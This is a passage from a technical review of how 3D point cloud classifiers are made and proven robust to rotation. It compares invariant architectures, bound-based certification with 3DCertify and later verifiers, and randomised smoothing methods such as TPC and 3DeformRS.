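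The choice of classes seems to matter for the main comparison. As a check, Chowdhury and colleagues retrained PointNet++ and RIConv++ on ten other, harder ModelNet40 classes. With the invariance loss, RIConv++ reached 75.1% on damaged objects and PointNet++ 61.1%. They take this as confirmation because the loss again helped both networks, but the two were far from level, at 14 points apart. This gap comes from a single training run and includes only one standard network, so it doesn't show that invariant designs are generally better on harder classes. It is still a good reason for developers to repeat the comparison on their own classes.

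### When to build invariance in

Built-in invariance is worth its drawbacks when objects can appear in any orientation and an error at even one pose has serious consequences. For an exactly invariant network, worst-case accuracy over all rotations equals ordinary accuracy, so testing each object in one pose is enough to measure it. An attacker who can only rotate the recorded points cannot change the prediction. This guarantee does not extend to rotating the real object in front of a scanner.

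RIConv++ is more accurate in the benchmark, but the invariance of Vector Neurons is more reliably exact. Either should be trained on noisy and incomplete objects, because doing so improved RIConv++ so much. If two classes are mirror images of each other, neither RIConv nor Vector Neurons can tell them apart without an extra input that distinguishes left from right.

Lippmann and Hamprecht report that equivariant networks often run more slowly, because their operations suit current hardware less well, and can be hard to train. They find mixed evidence on data efficiency. In some studies, networks with built-in equivariance improved faster as data grew, while augmentation gave better accuracy with little data. They advise against a general rule of always or never building equivariance in.

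A classifier that has to withstand any yaw but only small tilts, such as the sidewalk robot's, does not need full invariance, which also discards the direction of gravity. Training with random yaw and small tilts is simpler, and PointMLP's small deficit even under much wider rotations suggests that this training can work well.

If yaw invariance has to be exact, both designs can be adapted. A yaw changes neither the horizontal distance between two points nor their difference in height, so a network in the style of RIConv could use

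$$\sqrt{(x_1 - x_2)^2 + (y_1 - y_2)^2} \quad\text{and}\quad z_1 - z_2$$

along with each point's height. A Vector Neuron network could keep two-dimensional vectors for the horizontal directions and treat heights as ordinary numbers. The proofs above hold unchanged for $2 \times 2$ rotation matrices, and the heights can pass through ordinary layers, biases included. Chowdhury and colleagues tested no network of this kind, so its sensitivity to noise would have to be measured. Tilt changes both the heights and the horizontal distances, so the network would still have to learn to handle small tilts from tilted training objects.

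## Proving robustness by bounding the network's output

### Why tested angles leave gaps

A network trained to handle rotation, rather than designed to, may still fail at an untested angle. Suppose the correct class for a chair outscores the runner-up by 0.4 when the chair is rotated by 10° and by 12°. The runner-up could still score higher at 11°, because the two test results don't limit how quickly the scores change between those angles. Testing 11° would still leave untested angles on either side, and no finite number of tests can cover them all.

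A certificate closes them with a proof. For an object $P$ of class $y$ and rotations between $l$ and $u$, it establishes that

$$f_y(R_\theta P) - f_c(R_\theta P) > 0 \quad \text{for every } \theta \in [l, u] \text{ and every class } c \ne y.$$

The first tool to prove this for point cloud classifiers was 3DCertify, by Lorenz and colleagues. Finding the smallest lead exactly would take far too long for a network like PointNet, so 3DCertify works with a larger set of inputs that is easier to describe:

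1. Enclose all rotated copies of the object between linear functions of the angle.
2. Pass these bounds through the network, layer by layer, to obtain limits on the class scores.
3. Check that the correct class beats every other class within those limits.

The enclosure also contains point clouds that no rotation could produce. If the correct class scores highest for every point cloud in the enclosure, it scores highest for every rotated copy too.

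### Enclosing a turning point between two lines

Under yaw, the x-coordinate of a point follows the curve $x\cos\theta - y\sin\theta$. To enclose such a curve, 3DCertify uses a first-order Taylor approximation, which is the straight line that touches the curve in the middle of the range, and adds an allowance for how far the curve bends away from it. If $g(\theta)$ is a coordinate and $t$ the middle of the range, then

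$$g(\theta) = g(t) + g'(t)\,(\theta - t) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,g''(\xi)\,(\theta - t)^2$$

for some angle $\xi$ between $t$ and $\theta$. The value of $\xi$ is unknown, but it lies within the range, so limits on $g''$ over the whole range also limit the last term.

Lorenz and colleagues work this out for the point $(1, 1, 1)$ and yaw from −90° to 90°, or $\pm\pi/2$ in radians. The middle is $t = 0$, and the x-coordinate becomes

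$$\cos\theta - \sin\theta = 1 - \theta + R, \qquad R = \tfrac{1}{2}(-\cos\xi + \sin\xi)\,\theta^2.$$

To limit $R$, they use interval arithmetic, which calculates with ranges instead of single numbers. Over these angles, $\cos\xi$ lies in $[0, 1]$, $\sin\xi$ in $[-1, 1]$ and $\theta^2$ in $[0, \pi^2/4]$. The bracket therefore lies in $[-2, 1]$, and

$$R \in \tfrac{1}{2}\,[-2, 1]\cdot[0, \pi^2/4] = [-\pi^2/4,\; \pi^2/8] \approx [-2.47,\; 1.23].$$

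The x-coordinate therefore stays between the lines $1 - \theta - 2.47$ and $1 - \theta + 1.23$. The y-coordinate stays between $1 + \theta - 2.47$ and $1 + \theta + 1.23$, and the height stays at 1.

These bounds are valid but very loose. Interval arithmetic treats $\cos\xi$ and $\sin\xi$ as independent, so it lets the bracket reach −2, which would require a cosine of 1 and a sine of −1 at the same angle. No such angle exists. At −90°, the upper line reaches 3.80, although a point 1.41 from the axis cannot have an x-coordinate above 1.41.

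### The same point on a 2° interval

The bounds become much tighter over a yaw of −1° to 1°. In radians, $\theta$ now lies within ±0.01745, so $\theta^2$ is at most 0.000305. The cosine lies between 0.99985 and 1 and the sine within ±0.01745, which gives

$$R \in \tfrac{1}{2}\,[-1.01745, -0.98240]\cdot[0, 0.000305] \approx [-0.000155,\; 0].$$

The gap between the two lines has shrunk by a factor of about 24,000, from 3.70 to 0.000155. The range of angles is 90 times narrower, which reduces the largest $\theta^2$ by a factor of 8,100. The remaining factor of about three comes from the tighter ranges for the sine and cosine.

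Lorenz and colleagues therefore split a wide range into 2° pieces and attempt a separate proof for each, using a line that touches the curve in the middle of that piece. If every proof succeeds, the correct class has the highest score over the whole range.

### Carrying the bounds through the layers

For the second step, Lorenz and colleagues mainly use DeepPoly, an existing verifier that gives every neuron a linear upper and lower bound in terms of earlier neurons. Weighted sums cause no loss of precision, since a weighted sum of linear functions is again linear. The ReLU function has a kink at zero that a straight line can't follow. If its input $x$ can lie anywhere between $l < 0$ and $u > 0$, then

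$$\mathrm{ReLU}(x) \le \frac{u\,(x - l)}{u - l},$$

and either 0 or $x$ itself can serve as the lower bound. By substituting each layer's bounds into those of the next, DeepPoly can relate the class scores back to the rotation angle.

Linear bounds preserve the coordinates' shared dependence on the angle. In the 2° example, the x- and y-coordinates each range from about 0.982 to 1.017. If a neuron adds them, their separate ranges allow any sum from 1.965 to 2.035. But the x-coordinate falls as the y-coordinate rises, and adding the lines $1 - \theta$ and $1 + \theta$ gives exactly 2. With the allowances for curvature, the sum must lie between 1.9997 and 2, so the separate ranges overstate its variation by a factor of more than 200.

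### The difficulty with maximum pooling

PointNet computes each pooled feature as a maximum over every point in the cloud. Verifiers for image networks are designed for pooling over only a few inputs at a time, but point cloud networks may pool thousands.

Let $y = \max_i x_i$, where each input $x_i$ lies between $l_i$ and $u_i$. DeepPoly uses the input with the highest $l_i$ as a lower bound for $y$ and the highest $u_i$, a constant, as an upper bound. The constant is a valid bound, but it contains no information about how the feature changes with the angle. Lorenz and colleagues measured the gap between upper and lower bounds after each layer of PointNet and found that it widened considerably after the pooling layer.

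Their own upper bound keeps a slope where possible. If one input always exceeds the others, the maximum $y$ equals that input. For example, if $x_1$ lies in $[-1, -0.1]$ and $x_2$ in $[0, 1]$, then $y = x_2$.

If $x_1$ can instead go up to 0.25, either input may be the larger. 3DCertify then treats the two cases as two shapes in the space of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $y$, and computes their convex hull, the smallest shape without dents that contains both. The hull supplies two sloping upper bounds:

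$$y \le 0.2 + 0.2x_1 + x_2 \quad\text{and}\quad y \le 0.25 + 0.75x_2.$$

To limit the computation, 3DCertify keeps only the bound with the lower maximum. The left one can reach 1.25 and the right one only 1, so the result is

$$x_2 \le y \le 0.25 + 0.75x_2.$$

DeepPoly would give $x_2 \le y \le 1$. For every value of $x_2$ below 1, the new gap is a quarter as wide.

The computation needed for a convex hull grows exponentially with the number of inputs, so 3DCertify pools them in small groups. To find the maximum of 16 inputs, for example, it bounds the maximum of each half and then the larger of the two results. 3DCertify certified the same share of 64-point objects under yaw of ±3° with groups of 4, 8 and 12 inputs, but the average time rose from 56 seconds with groups of 4 to 119 seconds with groups of 12. Larger groups would have taken more than three hours per object.

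### Results for one, two and three axes

Lorenz and colleagues tested PointNet without its T-Nets, because verifiers of this kind can't bound them efficiently. They used 100 randomly chosen ModelNet40 test objects with 64 points each, and reported the share of correctly classified objects that were certified. The table compares 3DCertify with a simpler method that gives each coordinate a separate range. Both methods used 2° pieces.

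| Axes | Range on each axis | Pieces | Certified with separate ranges | Certified with 3DCertify |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw | ±20° | 20 | 70.7% | 96.7% |
| Yaw | ±60° | 60 | 54.3% | 95.7% |
| Yaw and one horizontal axis | ±5° | 25 | 6.5% | 89.1% |
| Yaw and one horizontal axis | ±10° | 100 | 3.3% | 73.9% |
| All three | ±2° | 8 | 1.1% | 69.6% |
| All three | ±5° | 125 | 0.0% | 58.7% |

For rotations about three axes, almost every certificate depends on the linear bounds, because the separate ranges let each point move independently and so allow distortions that no rotation would cause.

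The percentages are consistent with a total of 92 correctly classified objects. If that is the total, 3DCertify certified 88 of them for yaw within ±60°, 82 for rotations within ±5° about two axes, and 54 for rotations within ±5° about three axes. Certified accuracy, the share of all test objects that are both correctly classified and certified, would then be 88%, 82% and 54%. Because the sample is small, the 58.7% could differ from the rate on the full test set by about ten points in either direction.

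The yaw result is strong, since ±60° covers a third of all headings. The range for three axes is small. Turns of 5° about each axis tilt an object by at most 7.1°, less than half of the 15° that the sidewalk robot's specification requires, and barely change its heading.

Lorenz and colleagues also built a slower way of enclosing the rotated points, which samples angles and then optimises the bounds. It certified almost exactly the same objects as the Taylor method. For a rotation of ±1° about all three axes, the Taylor method took 9 milliseconds and the slower one took 391. These times cover only the enclosure. Passing the bounds through the network took about a minute, so a complete certificate isn't available in real time, although Lorenz and colleagues suggest that the Taylor method's speed could make it suitable for applications that need instant feedback.

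### An uncertified object may still be robust

A proof can fail because the bounds are too loose, even when no rotation fools the network. Suppose a classifier changed its answer only if the x-coordinate of the point $(1, 1, 1)$ exceeded 2. No yaw could fool it, but the upper line for the range from −90° to 90° reaches 3.80, so those bounds could not prove it robust.

The experiments contain many such cases. With a range of ±1.5° about all three axes and no splitting, 3DCertify certified only 8 of 92 objects (8.7%). With the range split into 2° pieces, it certified 54 objects over ±5°, which includes every rotation within ±1.5°. At least 46 of the objects it failed to certify at ±1.5° were therefore robust over that range.

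An attack can settle some of the remaining cases, because one misclassified rotation proves that the object isn't robust. Objects that are neither certified nor successfully attacked stay undecided. The true share of robust objects therefore lies between the certified share and the share that survives the attack, if both are measured on the same network, objects and range of rotations.

Lorenz and colleagues argue that certification could not extend much further, citing an attack success rate of 95% at ±2.81°, but that attack also stretched the objects. Using rotation alone, Zhao and colleagues fooled their PointNet on only 18.0% of objects within ±5.6°. Their network was different, but this suggests that better bounds could certify many more than 58.7% of objects at ±5°.

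### The price of splitting

Splitting makes wide yaw ranges feasible, but the number of pieces multiplies with each additional axis. A yaw range of ±60° can be split into 60 pieces of 2°, while the same range about all three axes would need $60^3 = 216{,}000$ pieces. If each piece took 56 seconds, the average for an unsplit proof at ±3°, the 60 pieces would take just under an hour per object and the 216,000 pieces about 140 days.

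The sidewalk robot must handle every yaw and leans of up to 15°. Two horizontal axes with ±15° each cover all the leans, so the specification would take $180 \times 15 \times 15 = 40{,}500$ pieces, or 26 days of computation per object. The pieces are independent, so many computers can share the work. Starting with larger pieces and splitting only those where the proof fails would also save time. Neither method can prove robustness where some rotation fools the network, as Zhao and colleagues found for most objects within a similar range of tilts.

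The proof would need far fewer pieces if the network were exactly invariant to yaw. The network's scores would then depend only on the object's tilt, so the 225 combinations of tilt would be enough, and checking them at the same speed would take about three and a half hours. However, 3DCertify would first need suitable bounds for that network's layers.

### Why larger clouds are harder to certify

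The results above are for objects with 64 points each, but PointNet normally receives 1,024. Lorenz and colleagues trained separate networks for different cloud sizes and tried to certify each for yaw of ±3° without splitting.

| Points per object | Certified with DeepPoly's pooling bound | Certified with 3DCertify's pooling bound |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 95.1% | 97.5% |
| 64 | 91.3% | 93.5% |
| 128 | 72.2% | 81.1% |
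| 256 | 51.1% | 66.7% |
| 512 | 39.3% | 49.4% |
| 1,024 | 28.1% | 37.1% |

The convex hull method helped most at 256 points, where it certified 15.6 percentage points more than DeepPoly, but the certified share still fell as clouds grew. Changing the pooling bound makes a large difference for the same network, so much of the decline probably comes from the proof method and not from larger clouds being easier to fool. Splitting would probably help here too, since at 64 points 3DCertify certified more objects over ±60° with splitting than over ±3° without it.

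Using fewer points is another option. In a separate experiment, ordinarily trained networks reached 85.7% accuracy with 64 points and 86.1% with 256. If the classes are as easy to tell apart as those in ModelNet40, a developer who needs certificates loses little accuracy by classifying clouds with fewer points. Thin or detailed objects may need more.

Provable training can also make a network easier to certify. It computes bounds on the scores during training and penalises the network if those bounds allow a wrong class. Lorenz and colleagues tested this against independent shifts of up to 0.01 in every coordinate, not against rotation. With 64 points, the certified share rose from 0% to 91.4%, but accuracy fell considerably, from 85.7% to 77.6%. With 2,048 points, the certified share was 94.9% and accuracy was 77.4%, so large clouds are not an obstacle in themselves.

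The figures for part segmentation are higher, but they are percentages of points rather than objects. For a PointNet that labels the parts of 1,024-point objects, 3DCertify certified 95.5% of the correctly labelled points under yaw of ±5°. A single object could still have dozens of uncertified points.

### What one certificate covers

Lorenz and colleagues do not certify robustness to translation or scaling, because they centre each object and scale it to the unit sphere, which cancels both but not rotation. They also rotate each object by a random yaw angle during preprocessing, but this only changes the heading from which the proof starts.

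Centring and scaling don't invalidate the certificate either. Rotating an object and then preprocessing it gives the same points as doing these steps in the opposite order, so a proof about the preprocessed cloud also holds for the raw one.

Each certificate applies to one set of points sampled from one object, around one starting pose. If a chair starts at a heading of 20° and is certified for ±60°, the proof covers headings from −40° to 80°. The network may still be right at 100°, but this isn't proven. Covering the full circle takes 180 pieces of 2°. A different sample of 64 points from the same chair needs a new proof, and so does every other chair. The 95.7% is therefore an estimate of how often a proof would succeed for new objects of the same kind, not a guarantee for any object that 3DCertify hasn't processed.

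The proof also covers only rotations of the recorded points. New scans of an object that has really turned can lie outside the enclosure.

### Later verifiers for point clouds

Several later methods give deterministic guarantees for point clouds, but they report results for other kinds of change. Mu, Ruan and colleagues (2022), in *3DVerifier*, solved the problem of the T-Nets, whose output matrix multiplies the points. Both factors of that product depend on the input, so the product isn't linear. If $a$ lies between $l_a$ and $u_a$, and $b$ between $l_b$ and $u_b$, then $(a - l_a)(b - l_b)$ can't be negative, and multiplying it out gives the linear lower bound

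$$ab \ge l_b\,a + l_a\,b - l_a l_b.$$

A similar argument gives the upper bound $ab \le u_b\,a + l_a\,b - l_a u_b$.

3DVerifier certifies robustness to limited shifts of each point. On a small PointNet without T-Nets and with 1,024 points per object, it certified robustness to shifts of up to 0.0135 in every coordinate on average, compared with 0.0085 for 3DCertify. Each step of its search took 14 seconds instead of 21. On a larger network with 512 points per object, 3DVerifier finished, while 3DCertify stopped after a few objects.

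A certificate for shifts also covers very small rotations. A point at distance 1 from the axis moves by 0.0135 when the object turns by 0.8°, so the average certificate would cover any rotation up to that angle. A shift certificate is a poor substitute for bounds designed for rotation, because it doesn't use the fact that all points turn together.

The figures for the full PointNet need more caution. For 1,024 points and max pooling, Mu and colleagues report an average certified shift of 0.374, nearly 28 times the figure for the small network without T-Nets. If the objects fit in a sphere of radius 1, shifts that large would make most shapes unrecognisable. The smallest certified shift in the same test was 0.001.

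Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, improved the pooling bound. Their method, MaxLin, finds the input $x_i$ with the highest upper limit $u_i$ and the second-highest upper limit $u_j$. Unless one input is certain to be the largest, the upper bound is a line that starts at $u_j$ when $x_i$ is at its lower limit and reaches $u_i$ when $x_i$ is at its upper limit:

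$$y \le u_j + s\,(x_i - l_i), \qquad s = \frac{u_i - u_j}{u_i - l_i}.$$

In the two-input example from 3DCertify, this gives $0.25 + 0.75x_2$, the same line as before, but without computing a convex hull. It also works on all inputs at once, so it doesn't need groups.

MaxLin certified 47.7% of objects on PointNet with 64 points and shifts of up to 0.005, taking 37 seconds each, while 3DCertify certified 40.7% and took 96 seconds each. With 256 points, both certified only 4.5%, but MaxLin was still more than twice as fast. Xiao and colleagues built MaxLin on 3DCertify and say it extends to 3D transformations, so it should also speed up certification for rotations. However, their PointNet experiments cover only shifts.

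*PointCert* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2023) guarantees that the predicted class stays the same as long as an attacker adds, deletes or modifies fewer than a certain number of points. Rotation moves nearly all of the points, so this guarantee doesn't help against it. *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain* (2025) certifies robustness to changes of limited overall size, but doesn't treat rotation specially.

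### Rotation verifiers for images

Work on certified rotation has advanced further for images. The DeepG method, which Lorenz and colleagues adapted for their slower enclosure, shows how a verifier can turn sampled angles into a proof. It calculates a pixel's value at several angles and fits a line below these values. The line may still cross the curve between samples, so DeepG also computes a limit $L$ on how fast the gap $r(\theta)$ between curve and line can change. Over a piece with middle $m$ and width $w$,

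$$r(\theta) \ge r(m) - L\,\frac{w}{2}.$$

If the right-hand side is negative, DeepG lowers the line by that amount. It tightens the correction by repeatedly splitting the piece with the worst bound.

In *Certified geometric robustness*, Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026) replaced DeepG's repeated optimisation with formulas that run in parallel on graphics processors, which were up to 526 times faster without losing precision. They note that splitting is a very effective way to gain precision, but that slow tools can't do much of it in practice. Faster enclosures would make less difference for point clouds, because the coordinates of a rotating point follow simple sines and cosines, which Taylor bounds already enclose in milliseconds. The time is spent bounding the network.

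A tighter enclosure could still reduce the number of pieces. *Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (2024) uses two line segments on each side of the curve instead of one, and proves that this encloses a smaller area. For rotated images, the relative advantage grew with the angle up to 15°. For points, the benefit would be largest with wide pieces, where the curves bend most.

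Some image verifiers also handle 3D changes of viewpoint. *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) certifies image classifiers against camera movement for mostly flat scenes, such as road signs and runways. It assumes that no object hides another as the camera moves, which avoids having to account for newly visible surfaces. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) bounds every image that a camera could record over a continuous range of poses, for scenes made of many small, blurred 3D blobs. A LiDAR counterpart would have to bound every scan of a turning object, including surfaces that come into view. It could then certify rotations of the object itself rather than of its recorded points.

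## Proving robustness by random sampling

3DCertify spends most of its running time propagating bounds through the layers of a network, and each new type of layer needs its own bounds. Randomised smoothing avoids this work by treating the network as a black box. It classifies many randomly altered copies of an object and derives a guarantee from how often the network predicts each class. The alteration is usually pixel noise for images, but it can be a random rotation for 3D objects.

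### Voting over random yaws

Chu, Li and Li (2022), in *TPC*, build a smoothed classifier from an ordinary one. For yaw, it works as follows:

1. Draw an angle from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$.
2. Turn the object by this angle and classify it with the original network.
3. Repeat many times and return the class with the most votes.

Let $p_A$ be the probability that a random copy gets the winning class A, and $p_B$ the probability that it gets the runner-up B. The smoothed classifier then gives the same answer after any yaw $\alpha$ with

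$$|\alpha| \le \frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big).$$

Here $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a normally distributed number with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 lies below $t$, and $\Phi^{-1}$ is its inverse. For example, $\Phi^{-1}(0.99) = 2.326$ and $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.326$. With $\sigma = 20°$, $p_A = 0.99$ and $p_B = 0.01$, the certified angle is $10° \times 4.652$, or about 46.5° in either direction.

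The proof relies on yaw angles adding up, so a turn by $\alpha$ followed by a turn by $\varepsilon$ is a turn by $\alpha + \varepsilon$. If the object is already turned by $\alpha$, the random angles, measured from its original pose, are centred on $\alpha$ instead of 0. The network's answer at each angle stays the same, and only the frequency of the angles changes. In the worst case, the network answers A at exactly the angles that become rarer, and the probability of A falls to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - |\alpha|/\sigma)$. The probability of B rises to at most $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p_B) + |\alpha|/\sigma)$. In the example, a yaw of 30° leaves A with at least 80% of the votes and B with at most 20%. Both limits reach 50% at 46.5°, so the guarantee covers only yaws smaller than that.

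### Confidence, and which model the guarantee covers

Nobody can calculate $p_A$ exactly for a neural network, so Chu and colleagues estimate it from 1,000 random yaws. From the number of votes for A, they compute a lower limit on $p_A$ that holds with 99.9% confidence. They use this limit as $p_A$ and set $p_B$ to $1 - p_A$, the highest probability the runner-up could have. The limit reaches 0.99 only if at least 999 of the 1,000 rotated copies are classified as A. Even if all 1,000 are, the limit is only 0.993, so with $\sigma = 20°$ the certified angle can't exceed about 49°. Certifying a larger angle requires a larger $\sigma$ or more samples.

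The guarantee is therefore probabilistic. In PointCert, Zhang and colleagues call a guarantee probabilistic if a certificate can be wrong with a stated error probability, and deterministic if certificates are always correct. An error probability of 0.1% is the chance that random sampling overestimates $p_A$, which can make the certified range too wide. It is not the share of rotations that fool the model. At this error probability, certifying 10,000 objects would produce at most ten such errors on average.

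The certificate also covers only the smoothed classifier. With $p_A = 0.99$, the original network may be wrong at one in a hundred random yaws, so a robot that runs it once per object gets no guarantee. The robot has to take the vote every time, which multiplies the computation by the number of copies. Because the vote uses a random sample of yaws, its result can also change from one run to the next when two classes are close. The usual remedy is to return no answer unless the lower limit on $p_A$ exceeds 0.5, as Niazi, Anani and colleagues (2026) do in *Randomized Manifold Smoothing for Formal Robustness to Semantic Perturbations*.

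Smoothing works badly if the network misclassifies the altered copies. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) describes this problem for copies altered by adding noise, and the standard solution, which is to train the network on noisy inputs. Chu and colleagues likewise trained their networks on transformed objects.

### A grid for rotations about changing axes

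The yaw formula fails when the axis can vary, because the angles of rotations about different axes don't simply add. A turn of 10° about the x-axis followed by 10° about the y-axis is a turn of 14.1° about a third axis, not 20°, and the reverse order gives a different rotation. If the object is tilted, the random rotations no longer follow a shifted version of the original distribution, so the proof fails.

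For such rotations, Chu and colleagues smooth with noise instead. The classifier adds an independent, normally distributed number with standard deviation $\sigma$ to every coordinate. Coordinate shifts do add up, so the same formula applies, with the total shift in place of the angle. For a changed cloud $P'$, the total shift is

$$\|P' - P\| = \sqrt{\sum_i \|p'_i - p_i\|^2},$$

and the class stays the same as long as this does not exceed the limit from the formula.

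A single certificate of this kind covers only tiny rotations, so TPC combines many:

1. Choose a grid of rotations spread over the range.
2. Rotate the object by each of them and estimate $p_A$ from 10,000 noisy copies.
3. Calculate how far the points can move between any rotation in the range and the nearest one on the grid.
4. Check that the same class wins at every grid rotation, and that each certified shift is at least as large as this distance.

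The third step closes the gaps between the tested rotations. A turn by a small angle $\theta$, in radians, moves each point by at most $\theta$ times its distance from the centre, and so shifts the whole cloud by at most $\theta\|P\|$. For rotations of up to $R$ radians about any axis, and a grid with $M$ steps of angle and axes about $1/M$ radians apart, the condition becomes

$$\frac{\sigma}{2}\Big(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\Big) \;\ge\; \frac{\sqrt{2}\,\pi}{4}\cdot\frac{R\,\|P\|}{M} \quad \text{at every grid rotation.}$$

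A cloud of 64 points with a root mean square distance of 0.6 from the centre has $\|P\| = 0.6 \times \sqrt{64} = 4.8$. For rotations of up to 10° and $M = 10$, the right-hand side is 0.093. If $\sigma$ is 0.05, $p_A$ must be at least 0.97 at every grid rotation. The grid has about 12,600 rotations, so one certificate would take 126 million classifications. Chu and colleagues report an average "inference time" of 9.56 milliseconds per object for rotations of up to 15°, which can hardly include a grid of this size.

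An error at any grid rotation could invalidate the certificate. TPC therefore divides the permitted error probability of 0.1% by the number of grid rotations, which keeps the confidence in the whole certificate at 99.9%.

### TPC compared with 3DCertify

Chu and colleagues tested TPC on a random subset of ModelNet40 with a 64-point PointNet. The table gives percentages. The certified share for TPC also includes objects that the network consistently assigns to a wrong class, while the share for 3DCertify includes only correctly classified objects.

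| Rotation | TPC, certified accuracy | 3DCertify, certified accuracy as calculated by Chu and colleagues | TPC, certified share | 3DCertify, certified share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yaw, ±20° | 84.2 | 81.8 | 99.0 | 96.7 |
| Yaw, ±60° | 83.8 | 81.0 | 98.1 | 95.7 |
| Any yaw | 81.3 | – | 95.2 | – |
| ±5° about each of three axes | 69.2 | 49.6 | 79.5 | 58.7 |
| Up to 5° about any axis | 78.5 | – | 89.4 | – |
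| Up to 10° about any axis | 69.2 | – | 79.5 | – |
| Up to 15° about any axis | 55.5 | – | 63.1 | – |

The most important result is the 69.2% for any rotation within 10°. Chu and colleagues prove that this range includes every combination of turns of up to 5° about three axes, so the same figure appears for both. TPC therefore certified a larger share than 3DCertify over a larger range of rotations.

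TPC's advantage for yaw is doubtful. Lorenz and colleagues reported only certified shares, and Chu and colleagues' conversion to certified accuracy implies that the 3DCertify network classified about 85% of objects correctly. A figure of 92% fits the published percentages better and would put certified accuracy for yaw within ±60° at 88%, above TPC's 83.8%. The two methods were tested on different objects, so neither figure establishes which is better. In certified share, the gap of 2.4 points corresponds to about two objects in the 3DCertify sample. For three axes, the gap is 21 points, which is too large to be due to chance.

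3DCertify's guarantee is also certain, and it applies to a single run of the network. TPC gives 99.9% confidence in a smoothed classifier that needs many runs per object, and its base network had extra training to give consistent answers on transformed copies. A developer who wants to run the network only once has good reason to prefer 3DCertify for yaw.

Sampling has an advantage on large point clouds because its certificate depends only on the votes, not on bounds that can loosen in the pooling layer. With 1,024 points and yaw within ±3°, TPC reached a certified accuracy of 90.5%, compared with 32.3% for 3DCertify by the same conversion. For any yaw, TPC's certified accuracy rose from 73.6% with 16 points to 83.8% with 1,024.

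None of these results covers the sidewalk robot's specification. Rotations of up to 15° about any axis include every lean of up to 15°, but only at headings close to the original.

### Four architectures in 3DeformRS

Pérez, Pérez and colleagues (2022), in *3DeformRS*, applied smoothing to four networks on two datasets. They draw rotation angles uniformly between $-\lambda$ and $\lambda$, which leads to a simpler certificate:

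$$|\alpha| \le \lambda\,(p_A - p_B).$$

Turning the object by $\alpha$ shifts this window of angles, which replaces a share $|\alpha|/(2\lambda)$ of them with new ones. At worst, A loses that share of the votes and B gains it, so A stays ahead as long as its lead was larger than $|\alpha|/\lambda$.

The table gives the average certified angle, with misclassified objects counted as zero. For rotations about two axes, the angle is the sum of both turns. CurveNet is a newer network that combines features along sequences of points.

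| Network | ModelNet40, yaw | ModelNet40, yaw and one horizontal axis | ScanObjectNN, yaw | Ordinary accuracy, ModelNet40 | Ordinary accuracy, ScanObjectNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointNet | 151° | 18° | 17° | 85.9% | 71.4% |
| PointNet++ | 83° | 19° | 22° | 90.0% | 83.5% |
| DGCNN | 74° | 19° | 18° | 90.0% | 78.0% |
| CurveNet | 44° | 22° | 29° | 93.8% | 81.5% |

PointNet's average of 151° is close to the maximum of 155° that its 85.9% accuracy would allow if every correctly classified object were certified for the full 180°. Pérez and colleagues attribute PointNet's lead to training augmentation, because it was the only network trained with random yaw on ModelNet40. It came last on ScanObjectNN, where it had no such training, and also on ModelNet40 once rotation about a horizontal axis was added.

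TPC's results support this explanation. CurveNet reached a certified accuracy of 85.4% for any yaw on ModelNet40 and PointNet reached 81.3%, presumably after similar training. When Pérez and colleagues trained PointNet++ and DGCNN with random yaw, certified robustness to yaw rose considerably and ordinary accuracy rose by 0.2 and 1.3 points respectively. The yaw column for ModelNet40 therefore reflects training more than architecture.

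The averages are somewhat optimistic for a single deployed model. Pérez and colleagues tried several values of $\lambda$ and kept the largest certified angle for each object. Each value defines a different smoothed classifier, and someone deploying a robot has to choose one before knowing which object it will encounter. In the comparison with 3DCertify, they tried up to 18 values, and picking the best of 18 certificates could raise the error probability from 0.1% to 1.8%.

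More fundamentally, the figures for two axes are estimates rather than strict guarantees. The formula adds the angles of the object's rotation to the random angles, but turns about different axes don't combine this way. A robot that receives a tilted object and then turns it at random is applying one rotation after the other. Just swapping the order of two 10° turns about perpendicular axes changes the result by 1.7°. The error is small for small angles.

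For yaw, where the formula is sound, Pérez and colleagues also tested the networks from the 3DCertify experiments. They certified at least 97.6% of correctly classified objects within ±3° at every cloud size, and all of them at 1,024 points, where 3DCertify certified 37.1%. On the same processor, 3DCertify took about 13,000 seconds for a range of 1° and 89,000 for 10°, apparently for its whole set of 100 objects. 3DeformRS took about 40 seconds for each value of $\lambda$, regardless of the range.

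### Averaging over every yaw

If $\lambda$ is 180°, the window covers the full circle. Angles that drop out at one end come back in at the other, so turning the object changes nothing. To see this, let $f_c(P)$ be the network's score for class $c$, and average it over all yaws:

$$F_c(P) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi} f_c\big(R_z(\theta)P\big)\,d\theta.$$

For an object that has turned by $\alpha$,

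$$F_c\big(R_z(\alpha)P\big) = \frac{1}{2\pi}\int_0^{2\pi} f_c\big(R_z(\theta+\alpha)P\big)\,d\theta = F_c(P),$$

because $\theta + \alpha$ runs through the same circle as $\theta$. The averaged classifier is exactly invariant to yaw, whatever network it is built from, and a yaw certificate for it is trivial. The general formula misses this. With $p_A = 0.6$ and $p_B = 0.3$, it certifies only $180° \times 0.3 = 54°$, although the answer is the same at every yaw.

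The only remaining question is accuracy. If the network classifies a chair as a table at most headings, the average will be wrong at all of them. For a network trained with random yaw, averaging should reduce accuracy only slightly. TPC certified 95.2% of objects for any yaw, and 81.3% were both certified and correctly classified, so the accuracy of its smoothed PointNet was between 81.3% and 86.1%. A full average would probably have an accuracy in or near this range, and every correct prediction would count as certified.

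Software can average over only a finite number of headings. With 36 evenly spaced headings, the result is exactly invariant to turns by multiples of 10°, but not to other turns. With 1,000 random headings, the vote is reliable when one class has a clear lead. If the top two classes' true shares of the vote are 60% and 30%, the sample almost never reverses their order, but with 46% and 44% it does so about a quarter of the time. A network with built-in yaw invariance avoids this problem.

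The same argument works for all of SO(3) if the rotations are drawn uniformly. The network then has to classify objects correctly in most orientations, including upside down, so accuracy is likely to drop more.

### Using invariance to certify other changes
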